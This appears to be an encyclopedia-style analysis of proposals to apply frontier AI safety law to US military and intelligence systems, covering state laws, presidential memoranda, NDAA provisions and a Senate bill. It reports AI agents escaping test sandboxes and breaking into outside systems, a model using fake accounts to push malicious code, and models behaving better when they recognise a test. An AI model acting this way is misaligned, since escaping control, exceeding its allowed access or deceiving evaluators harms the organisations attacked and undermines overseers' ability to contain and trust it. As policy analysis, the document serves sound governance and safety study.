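# Proposals to apply frontier AI safety requirements to military and intelligence systems

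## Frontier safety rules and how military and intelligence AI is governed now

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Frontier safety requirements are the legal duties that the European Union, California and New York have placed on the companies that develop these models since 2024. Broadly, a developer must evaluate its models for severe risks, report serious incidents, keep the models secure, and publish and follow a safety framework. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Keeping a model secure mostly means protecting its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who copies them has the model.

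Lawmakers are concerned about rare but large risks. A model might help someone build a biological weapon, carry out a major cyberattack without human supervision, or escape its operators' control. Loss of control is the main worry about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend.

Armed forces and intelligence agencies now use the same models, often with more sensitive data and for more serious purposes than civilian customers do. The civilian duties mostly do not apply to that use. In the United States, the president governs it mainly through memoranda, and Congress has added some requirements through the annual defence policy law.

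### The civilian yardstick

California's law is the natural reference point because New York copied much of it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Most of its duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk, protect unreleased weights and respond to incidents. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They must report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

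Under California's definition of catastrophic risk, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A model could misbehave badly and often without meeting this definition.

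New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the state adopted California's thresholds and most of its language on frameworks and transparency reports, but gives developers less time to report an incident than California does. New York also created an office inside its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. The state attorney general can impose penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

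The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must then evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

California and New York let a developer choose its own thresholds, tests and safeguards, and penalise it for concealing or ignoring them. Neither state requires a developer to pass a government examination before releasing a model. Holding the Pentagon to the same standard would therefore require at least written procedures, test records and an outside party to receive the results. The outside party is the hard part to transfer, because the state laws rely on publication and a classified programme cannot publish. SB 53 partly addresses this problem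 for companies by letting a developer redact a document to protect national security, provided that it describes and justifies the redaction as far as secrecy permits and keeps the full text for five years.

Both state laws exclude risk from lawful federal activity from their definition of catastrophic risk, and the EU's AI Act excludes military, defence and national security uses. The state laws also face federal pressure. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to the law firm DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The administration has sought voluntary cooperation on testing before release. The News International's *US plans to accelerate development and use of AI for national security* (2026)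 describes an effort, as of June, to have developers willingly share their most advanced systems for government cybersecurity tests.

### How governments obtain frontier models

A government can buy a commercial model unmodified, adapt one for its classified networks, or build its own. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, agencies should start from commercial or open-source technology. They may customise a commercial system or develop their own if security or the mission rules that out.

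In the simplest arrangement, an agency buys much the same model that the public uses. Any evaluations the developer ran for its civilian customers apply to the agency's model too, but they are less informative about how the agency uses it. Trump evidently thought agencies were behind, since he told them to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to the national security workforce.

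Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so a company has to install its model inside them or host it in an accredited facility. It may also alter the model for the customer. In May 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The civilian approach to safety is hardest to apply in this arrangement, because the company that knows how the model behaves may not see what users ask of it or which tools and data they connect to it, and the agency that sees these things did not train the model. If someone has altered the model since the developer tested it, the test results may no longer hold.

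There is little public evidence about frontier models built by agencies themselves. But Trump has ordered work that would help an agency build one, including a plan for high-security computing facilities and exchanges through which agencies can share data and models. An agency that trained its own model would be both developer and user, so no company would carry out the duties that SB 53 places on developers.

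The US government currently depends on suppliers for frontier AI. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, contains separate assessments of the memorandum by two former officials, Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz. Nguyen, who was the first chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), wrote that the United States is among the largest customers of a technology it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". This dependence had already become a practical problem when Anthropic, the developer of Claude, refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

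Meanwhile, government use of AI has spread. In March 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the federal classification system, issued guidance on using AI with sensitive information. *Responsible Use of CNSI and CUI with AI* (2026) acknowledges that agencies often adopt AI faster than anyone can write guidance and risk policies for it. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reported that by October the Pentagon was starting a pilot to have AI help run the classification process.

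### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

President Biden signed the earlier policy, National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), in October 2024. It applied mainly to government rather than to private companies, according to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents. A companion framework sorted uses of AI by risk. It prohibited some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or removing the human from decisions critical to a president's use of nuclear weapons. It classed others as high-impact, which agencies could pursue only after assessing the risks, testing the system and arranging for human oversight, unless a senior official granted a waiver. Nguyen notes that, for frontier models themselves, the Biden administration relied on voluntary testing through the National Institute of Standards and Technology,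 a civilian body.

Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" in a single sentence of NSPM-11. The White House case against it was that it had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single vendors. The replacement has four pillars:

- **Adoption.** Agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay".
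- **Adaptation.** They should adapt commercial and open-source technology from a range of suppliers, and share what they customise or build.
- **Assurance.** AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Agencies must test them, and must make sure that no supplier can disable or alter a system in use without the government's approval.
- **Accountability.** Agencies may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads answer for compliance.

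Two of the memorandum's assurance terms, steerability and controllability, come close to the concerns behind frontier safety law. Section 6 defines steerability as "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues a given set of objectives, which researchers would recognise as a version of alignment. Controllability means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". Under this definition, an agency could meet the standard by noticing a failure and fixing it afterwards, without having to show that a person could stop the system before it did harm.

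The unclassified text also has no counterpart to the concept of catastrophic risk. It does not require agencies to check whether a model can help make a biological weapon or tries to evade oversight, and no level of capability triggers extra precautions. Its definition of AI incident response centres on degraded performance and lost or spilled data, whether from malfunction or attack, and would poorly fit a model that did its job well while deceiving the people in charge of it. Under SB 53, by contrast, a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can be a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt.

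Most of the substance was to come later, in documents due 90 or 120 days after signature.

| Due date | Task | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 (90 days) | Update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons | Secretary of Defense |
| 3 September 2026 | Governance policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems; Office of Management and Budget |
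| 3 September 2026 | Classified annex | No office named |
| 3 September 2026 | Plan for computing facilities and an AI test range | President's science adviser; Office of Management and Budget |
| 3 October 2026 (120 days) | Faster procurement of models from several vendors | Secretary of Defense; Director of National Intelligence; heads of agencies with intelligence arms |
| 3 October 2026 | Joint strategy for AI risk management, with baseline security practices | Director of National Intelligence; Secretary of Defense; NSA director |
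| 3 October 2026 | Standard methods for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the government's term for checking that a system works as required | Secretary of Defense, through the NSA director; Director of National Intelligence |

The risk strategy and the testing methods go to White House officials before publication, and the government has to publish the testing methods only "where appropriate". When a document has not appeared, an outsider therefore cannot tell whether the government missed the deadline or finished the document and chose not to publish it.

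Analysts disagree about how much changed in June. Michael Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, found "more continuity than change" beneath the rhetoric, since both administrations wanted humans to remain responsible for what AI does. Civil-liberties advocates see the same text as a retreat. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of offering only lip service to constitutional rights and privacy law. Horowitz is right about the principles, but the change in form matters more for checking compliance. Biden's framework required specific steps for particular uses, so an inspector could check whether an agency had taken them. A general duty to be accountable and lawful is much harder to inspect against until someone specifies what it requires.

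### The governance policy for national security systems

The governance policy due on 3 September was supposed to provide the detail. Trump told the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, to write it with the Office of Management and Budget. The policy was to cover national security systems, which US law defines as government information systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons or similar functions. Other federal systems already have AI rules under M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the budget office that requires agencies to test high-impact AI before use, assess its effects and monitor it afterwards, but the memorandum does not apply to national security systems. The new policy had to contain implementation and reporting requirements, and it should match the civilian rules as closely as possible "to the extent appropriate".

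No such policy had appeared in public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. One may exist in unpublished form, but there was still a gap, because Trump revoked the old framework on the day he signed and gave officials 90 days to write its successor. Statutes, Directive 3000.09 and any internal agency policies still applied, but the military and the intelligence agencies no longer shared a public standard, which is the text a frontier safety proposal would most naturally amend.

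Cybersecurity for the same systems is better governed. A companion directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, sets out the structure of the Committee on National Security Systems and the role of the NSA director as National Manager for these systems. The director can issue emergency directives across the government and regularly assesses how secure each agency is, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*. The director can therefore give orders about a vulnerable classified network, but the government has not publicly given anyone the same authority over a model that behaves dangerously on that network.

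In October 2026 the administration set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). The report is due in early 2027 and may lead to more policy. Clayton, who is responsible for it, oversees agencies that are major users of AI.

### Memoranda, statutes and the NDAA

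A presidential memorandum is an order to agency heads, most of whom the president can dismiss. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the four pillars to appear as terms in government contracts (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). But a president can also revoke such an order alone and immediately. NSM-25 lasted less than twenty months, and Trump or any successor could revoke NSPM-11 in the same way. In its closing section, Trump also disclaimed any right that a person could enforce in court against the government, so if an agency ignores the memorandum, it is up to the president to enforce it.

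A statute stays in force until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. It can forbid what a president would like to do and require an agency to report to people outside the executive branch. The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters for the military's drone efforts, shows both Congress's power and its limits. Vincent obtained the one-page memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Dated 30 November, it sets deadlines for the project, with first operations by October 2027. The new command needs authorisation from Congress, but the officials in charge also wrote that, if legislation does not come, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". More broadly, Horowitz reports mounting concern that parts of the administration might not feel bound by rules that Congress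 sets. He still wants Congress to keep watching this field through the defence bill, and Nguyen wants it to write the main elements of NSPM-11 into law.

Congress usually legislates on military AI through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defence policy each year. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees each write a version and amend it in markup sessions. Each chamber then debates and amends its bill on the floor. The two versions always differ, so senior members negotiate a compromise text, sometimes in a formal conference committee but in recent years more often in private talks. Both chambers vote on the compromise, normally without changing it, and the president signs or vetoes it. Congress can override a veto, as it did when Trump vetoed the act for fiscal year 2021. An AI provision can fail at any of these stages. A clause that only one chamber has passed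 is especially at risk in the compromise talks, because negotiators can drop it without a public vote on the clause itself.

The NDAA is an attractive vehicle for legislation because it reliably passes. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe it as one of the few "must-pass" bills each year and point out that Congress has long used it for more than routine defence business. The programme that helped to secure Soviet nuclear weapons began as a proposed NDAA amendment, and the 2019 act in effect barred the government from using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The act for fiscal year 2026 contained nearly two dozen AI provisions. One required the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, and another created a steering committee of senior officials to plan for much more advanced AI, including policy on evaluation and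 risk.

These provisions are harder to revoke than NSPM-11 but will take longer to carry out. The assessment framework is not due until June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems, by which time companies will have released several more generations of models. Congress set no performance thresholds and left terms such as "governance structures" undefined, so the department will largely decide what the law requires of it. A statutory deadline also does not guarantee visible action. The Pentagon had to set up the steering committee by 1 April 2026, but at the end of June Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign that it had, though Congress had not required the department to announce it. The committee's report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027.

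## The arguments for and against common safety requirements

The case for going further than the NDAA does, and holding armed forces and intelligence agencies to the duties that civilian developers already have, rests on four premises:

1. Severe risks come from what a model can do and how it behaves.
2. A model's abilities and behaviour stay the same when a government owns or operates it.
3. Military and intelligence agencies give models access to weapons, classified networks and secrets, so a failure there could do more harm.
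4. Secrecy keeps outsiders from noticing and correcting mistakes.

If all four hold, the duties should follow the model, whoever is using it.

### The model, its owner and its surroundings

The risk depends partly on the model's abilities, since a model that cannot plan a cyberattack cannot plan one for any user. It also depends on the tools the model can use, the safeguards around it and the people who act on its output. A model used to summarise travel regulations poses little risk, but the same model poses much more once it can run commands on a network. A duty to test for dangerous abilities can therefore apply to the model wherever it is used, but someone has to check separately that a person can stop each system built around it.

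The argument that it doesn't matter who owns a model is much stronger for misalignment than for misuse. An agency that buys an unaltered commercial model gets the same weights as any other customer, and so the same tendencies. But much of civilian frontier safety law is meant to keep criminals and terrorists from getting expert help, and an analyst with a security clearance is less likely than an anonymous member of the public to want to make a nerve agent. A government may also lawfully do things that would be crimes for a company, such as breaking into a foreign network.

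The stakes can be higher in military use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, warns in *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) that misalignment could lead to a loss of control as capable models become entrenched in national security work. It adds that an enemy could deliberately cause misalignment by poisoning a model's training data. A foreign intelligence service has far more reason to do that to a targeting system than to a shopping assistant. But most military use has little to do with weapons. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) plans to give three million civilian and military staff access to leading models, and many of them will presumably use these for office work. Applying the strictest requirements to all such use would be hard to justify.

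### Agents that left their test environments

The worry about misalignment became harder to dismiss as hypothetical in July 2026, after an incident during OpenAI's tests of the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. OpenAI ran the models as agents (models that take actions through software tools) inside a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents began to communicate with one another through an internal software service, exploited an unknown flaw in that service to escape, and broke into the systems of the AI startup Hugging Face. OpenAI called these actions an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

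OpenAI stopped training for two weeks and tightened its controls. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that it happened again on 20 September, on a smaller scale. An agent that was working on an information-search task without permission to use the internet found that it could send queries to a public chatbot through the service that translates web addresses into numerical ones. OpenAI paused training a second time. By then it had also acknowledged dozens of other incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia.

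OpenAI's first disclosure prompted Anthropic to search more than 141,000 records of its own hacking tests. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that the company found three cases in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations, mostly through ordinary weaknesses such as poor passwords, but no sign of lasting harm. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the firm that helped run the tests had left the connection open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January, which the first search had missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

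Anthropic's cases are weaker evidence of misalignment than OpenAI's because its models were acting on false information about where they were. Anthropic seems to have overstated this point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a critic's complaint that the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked the letter back. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled this better. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), by contrast, discusses that company's incident as a case of misalignment in training and evaluation.

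Similar trouble occurred even when a government body ran the test. While the UK's AI Security Institute was evaluating Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

None of these companies or agencies reported an escape on a military network, and none of the incidents involved a weapon. A model inside a classified network could not have taken the routes that these agents took to the internet. It could still reach other systems on the same network, though, and OpenAI had also believed that its sandbox was isolated. The test conditions are more worrying because they resemble military use. The worst incidents involved models that had been told to break into computers and ran without their usual safeguards, which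 is closer to the work of an offensive cyber unit than to ordinary customer use. OpenAI says that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe, but this is less reassuring for an agency that has asked for a model with fewer restrictions.

The incidents also support the premise about secrecy. Anthropic looked for its three cases because a competitor had gone public. Two of the three organisations did not know that anyone had been in their systems until Anthropic told them. Anthropic found the fourth case while gathering records to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Among classified programmes, one programme's disclosure might never prompt another to search, since the staff of one may not know that the other exists.

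Secrecy makes outside correction harder but does not rule it out. Civilian developers also keep secrets. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. But METR had seen the evidence, and it kept the right to tell readers when a conclusion depended on redacted material. A classified programme could offer a similar arrangement to reviewers with security clearances.

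### How well anyone can rule out misalignment

If developers could show that their models were safe, the military could rely on their assurances and the argument for further duties would be weaker. Anthropic has made one of the most detailed attempts to show this. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably catch much of what remained. Anthropic nonetheless raised its overall risk rating from "very low" to "low", as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, points out.

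Three METR researchers then reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because training or safeguards had made them trustworthy. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the risk were higher. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

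The review was fairly light, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and did not study military systems, but it is still relevant to them. Reassurance based on a model's limits stops being valid as models improve, and the Pentagon wants each new model almost as soon as it comes out. Much of Anthropic's case also depends on watching how its own staff use the models, and it may be unable to do that on a classified network. On the other side, Anthropic judged that misalignment was less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use than through use inside the company, where models help to build their successors.

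A deeper problem with testing is that a model may behave well because it recognises a test. Anthropic listed this among the limitations of its report. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the AI Security Institute's tests, but Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether better training or awareness of the test explained the difference, XenoSpectrum reported. Cotra (2026) concludes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A law that required an agency to prove that its models are aligned would therefore require something no developer can do. An agency can, however, run the tests that exist, record their weaknesses and show the results to someone else.

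### The case for leaving the military out

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the most forceful official argument for speed in the January strategy. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He ordered officials to arrange for the newest models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and listed test and evaluation among the areas in which they should remove "blockers". Hegseth expects troops to find out what works by using AI and reporting back within days, so a month's delay would also mean they lose a month of learning. Emil Michael, the department's research chief, has likewise said that it used too little AI in the past (Annett and Giordano, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*). If a rival gets better at finding missiles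 or defending networks while American officials are still reviewing new models, people may die as a result.

But Hegseth asserted the comparison without estimating either risk, and he did not define "imperfect alignment", which could mean anything from a chatbot that flatters its user to an agent that attacks the wrong network. Congress had just asked for more than that in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which, as Basumallik and colleagues point out, requires the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing security risks when it sets security rules for contractors. Accidents also cause delays. OpenAI had to stop training twice in less than three months because it had not contained its agents. And most civilian frontier duties, such as keeping test records and reporting incidents, need not hold up a deployment. Delay is therefore a serious objection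 to requiring advance approval of every model update, but a weak one to requiring a record of what went wrong.

Opponents can also say that the armed forces already test what they use. Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials normally review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service, which is more demanding than anything in California's law. But this review doesn't cover a model that drafts intelligence assessments or writes code for a command network, because such a model is not a weapon, even if commanders act on what it produces.

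Some civilian rules would fit military systems badly. A state law treats skill at hacking as a warning sign, but a military cyber unit needs a model with that skill. A threshold of 50 deaths makes little sense for a bomb. A commander may also reasonably accept a model that is often wrong if the alternative is no information. These differences are good reasons to change the thresholds and to ask whether the model did what its commander ordered and nothing else, but they don't justify dropping the tests for misalignment, because commanders don't want weapons that choose their own aims.

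Security officials also worry that foreign spies could use test results and incident reports to learn which models an agency relies on, what they can do and how to make them fail. This is a nearly decisive argument against publication. It is a weaker argument against classified reports, because an agency has to keep some record of its failures to fix them, but each additional office that holds a copy increases the risk of theft.

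The remaining objection is that a technical regulator has no mandate to weigh the danger of a faulty model against the danger of losing a battle, whereas voters choose a president to command the armed forces and can punish a bad decision. This is a fair objection to giving a civilian AI office a veto over operations, but not to legislation, since members of Congress are also elected and the Constitution gives them the power to make rules for the armed forces. The objection also depends on the president knowing the risk, and a president cannot weigh the two dangers if nobody has tested the model or if the results never leave the office that bought it.

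### Whether frontier safety practice is worth copying

Some critics of the Pentagon's haste also distrust the proposed safety requirements. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argue that frontier AI companies have adopted the terms of safety engineering but dropped its content, and that defence agencies would lower their standards by adopting the companies' version.

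Their argument starts from how engineers assess a dangerous machine. Elected representatives and regulators first decide how much risk society will tolerate for a particular use. Engineers turn that into a threshold, identify the ways the system could cause harm, and remove or reduce them. They then write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system meets the threshold in a defined setting. Thresholds can be numerical. On one common scale, a protective device at the lowest level may fail up to one time in ten when needed, and a device at the highest level no more than one time in 10,000. Under the Pentagon's own standard, MIL-STD-882, engineers must eliminate hazards where they can and minimise the rest.

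Frontier companies, in this account, apply a much looser standard. They promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but they don't define the term or give a probability. Google DeepMind's safety framework used the safety case to help set a target, although a safety case is meant to show that a system meets a target set by somebody else. Companies also test models on general tasks, whereas aviation regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements. Khlaaf and Myers West think the Pentagon is already doing the same as the companies. Its Task Force Lima, which was supposed to work out how to evaluate these models for defence, looked at general capabilities and was then replaced by a unit for rapid experimentation. They fear that an official who sees the words "safety case" will assume that the model has passed a traditional safety examination.

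Much of this criticism still holds. Anthropic stated its 2026 conclusions in phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", and California lets each developer choose its own thresholds. The escapes are also consistent with the criticism, since Anthropic's began with a misunderstanding about a network connection. One lesson OpenAI drew was that security controls should be independent of one another, which is an old rule in safety engineering.

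But Khlaaf and Myers West also dismissed autonomous action by models as speculative, and the events of 2026 have made that part of their argument outdated. Traditional methods struggle with this kind of failure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, engineers need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure, under conditions that resemble real use. They have to repeat those trials for each new model, and new models arrive every few months. If a model can distinguish trials from real use, even passing every trial is very weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

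The two traditions can work together. Apollo Research proposes that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies add two kinds of evaluation to their existing testing: one for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, and one for whether safeguards would hold if the model tried to get round them. Officials would write down an acceptable failure rate before testing began. Apollo does such testing itself and would presumably gain from the demand, but its proposal addresses much of the objection because the government, not the supplier, would set the threshold. It would not solve the problem of models that recognise a test. Whether common requirements raised or lowered standards would depend on how Congress drafted them. If frontier evaluations were added to MIL-STD-882 and the weapons reviews, the armed forces would lose nothing. A clause that let a company's published framework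 replace those checks would do the damage that Khlaaf and Myers West predict.

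## Which systems would be covered

Lawmakers have defined which systems a safety requirement covers by who built the model, how many people use it, what they use it for, and whether its purpose is military. Each criterion leaves some systems out, as three hypothetical examples illustrate.

Suppose a defence ministry buys a frontier model from a company and gives it, unaltered, to 50,000 staff for office work. The company also tunes a version for a classified network, where 60 analysts use it to recommend targets for air strikes. The ministry separately trains its own frontier model, which 25 operators use to break into foreign computer networks. The ministry is assumed to be the Department of Defense when American rules are discussed, and the defence ministry of a member state when European rules are.

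### The Gillibrand bill

U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) in June 2026. The bill would require incident reporting and approval before deployment, but the two requirements would cover different systems.

The reporting duty covers only contractors that develop or provide a frontier model. The bill defines this as any general-purpose, foundation or other large-scale model that the Secretary of Defense designates as having "significant national security relevance" because of its scale, capability, operational use or potential for misuse. The Secretary must consult the Pentagon's chief AI officer and, as appropriate, the Secretary of Commerce. Designation is more flexible than California's computing threshold, which will go out of date if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power. But the definition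 sets no deadline or minimum list, so the Secretary could designate nothing. If Congress passed the bill soon, the first Secretary responsible for designations would probably be Hegseth, who has told officials to remove obstacles to adoption.

A company that qualifies must report incidents involving any model that it develops, trains, fine-tunes, hosts or provides, including models that the Pentagon has never bought. OpenAI's July escape, which involved an unreleased research model, could therefore have been reportable. It is less clear which intermediaries qualify. A "covered contract" can be for fine-tuning, hosting or integration, but a "covered contractor" has to develop or provide the frontier model itself. A defence firm that adapts another company's model and delivers it to the Pentagon probably counts as providing it, but a firm that only runs the servers may not.

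The contract clause cannot cover the ministry's own cyber model, because there is no contractor. The bill partly makes up for this by requiring the Secretary to tell Congress about incidents the department itself discovers with any AI model, whoever built it. For an in-house model, Congress would therefore learn only about incidents the department had noticed.

The approval duty depends on use. The Secretary must classify at least five kinds of use as "high-consequence":

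- selecting targets for nuclear weapons, or launching or detonating them
- supporting decisions about lethal targeting
- supporting cyber operations that are likely to have effects outside the department's own systems
- autonomous weapons
- analysing individual US persons inside the country

A model's origin makes no difference here, so the targeting model and the in-house cyber model would both need a senior official's approval. The office model would not need it, which seems right.

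The bill might still not cover some important uses. Its definitions also give time-sensitive decision support and mission-critical logistics as examples of high-consequence use, but the mandatory list omits them, so a Secretary could argue that adding them is optional. An agent that maintains a command network's software is not clearly on either list, though it could do a lot of damage if it were misaligned. The bill also requires approval only for "operational deployment", which excludes testing and experimentation in a controlled environment.

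The bill applies only to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA and several other intelligence agencies but not the CIA.

### Section 1533 and its 500-user test

The other American definition is already law. Under the U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), the Pentagon must assess every "major" AI system, and a system is major only if it passes three tests:

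1. It is part of, or materially affects, an information system that the government classes as high-impact, or one whose compromise would have a serious adverse effect on operations, assets or people.
2. At least 500 people in the department use it in a year.
3. It supports military operations, training or planning, or functions of the department such as administration and human resources.

The third test excludes almost no systems, and the first is also fairly broad, since federal security standards use the phrase "serious adverse effect" for a system of moderate impact. In practice, the number of users decides most cases. The office model would qualify if staff connected it to an important information system. The targeting model, with 60 users, and the cyber model, with 25, would not qualify, though both are far more dangerous.

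A user threshold has a practical purpose, because the Pentagon may have thousands of AI tools and an office that had to assess all of them would assess none of them well. But the number of users is a poor measure of a frontier model's risk, and it becomes a worse one as agents take over more of the work. Congress did not define "user", and an operator who directs a thousand copies of an agent would presumably count as one user.

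Section 1533 also excludes any system that the department uses only for research, development, testing or evaluation and has not deployed for operational use. Basumallik and colleagues say these two exclusions arguably cover the frontier of the Pentagon's own AI work, where the stakes may be highest and monitoring hardest. They think it is plausible that only a few people would have access to some of the most powerful systems.

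Section 1533 still partly covers the excluded systems. The assessment framework is supposed to address all AI models the department currently uses, and a separate set of guidelines is supposed to address models it is considering. But Congress required assessments only for major systems and left it unclear how far the framework governs the rest. A model's origin doesn't matter under Section 1533, so an in-house model with enough users would qualify.

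Congress used wider language elsewhere in the same act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), Section 1512 requires a cybersecurity and governance policy for all AI systems used within the department. That policy deals with threats such as poisoned data and unauthorised access, so it should protect the cyber model from an enemy, but it does not assess what the model might do by itself. For the intelligence agencies, Section 6603 addresses publicly available models in classified environments and calls for testing standards for common uses of AI, which might well not include a specialised use by a small team.

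### Government work under the California and New York laws

Neither California's law nor New York's has a general exemption for companies that sell to the armed forces. The developer of the office model would have its usual duties under both laws. It would also have some duties for the targeting model, because California's requirement to publish a report also covers substantially modified frontier models. The company could redact the report.

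Both laws exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, so a company would not have to assess the risk that its model helps the Air Force kill many people in a lawful strike. But an agent that escapes its operators' control and attacks the wrong network is not obviously engaged in lawful federal activity, so a court could find that the company still has to consider that risk. California's rule on models that deceive their developer is poorly suited to classified use, because a model on a classified network would be more likely to deceive the agency than the developer.

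California's law does not cover the ministry's own model, because a state generally cannot regulate the federal government directly. The law's revenue threshold also makes little sense for a government department.

Even the duties on companies may not last, because a federal frontier safety bill, the Great American AI Act, would override state AI laws on a large scale. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the bill the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thinks the override would make the bill as written do more harm than good.

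### The EU exemption

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems "where and in so far" as they are placed on the market, put into service or used "with or without modification ...". The exemption covers both public and private organisations. A related clause exempts systems outside the EU market if people in the EU use their output exclusively for those purposes.

The EU AI Act's exemption for systems used "exclusively" for military purposes is not limited to purpose-built military products. Under Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a system sold for civilian purposes is also exempt when an army uses it, even without modification. "Exclusively" therefore describes a particular sale or use, so the Act can still apply to the same product when a hospital uses it.

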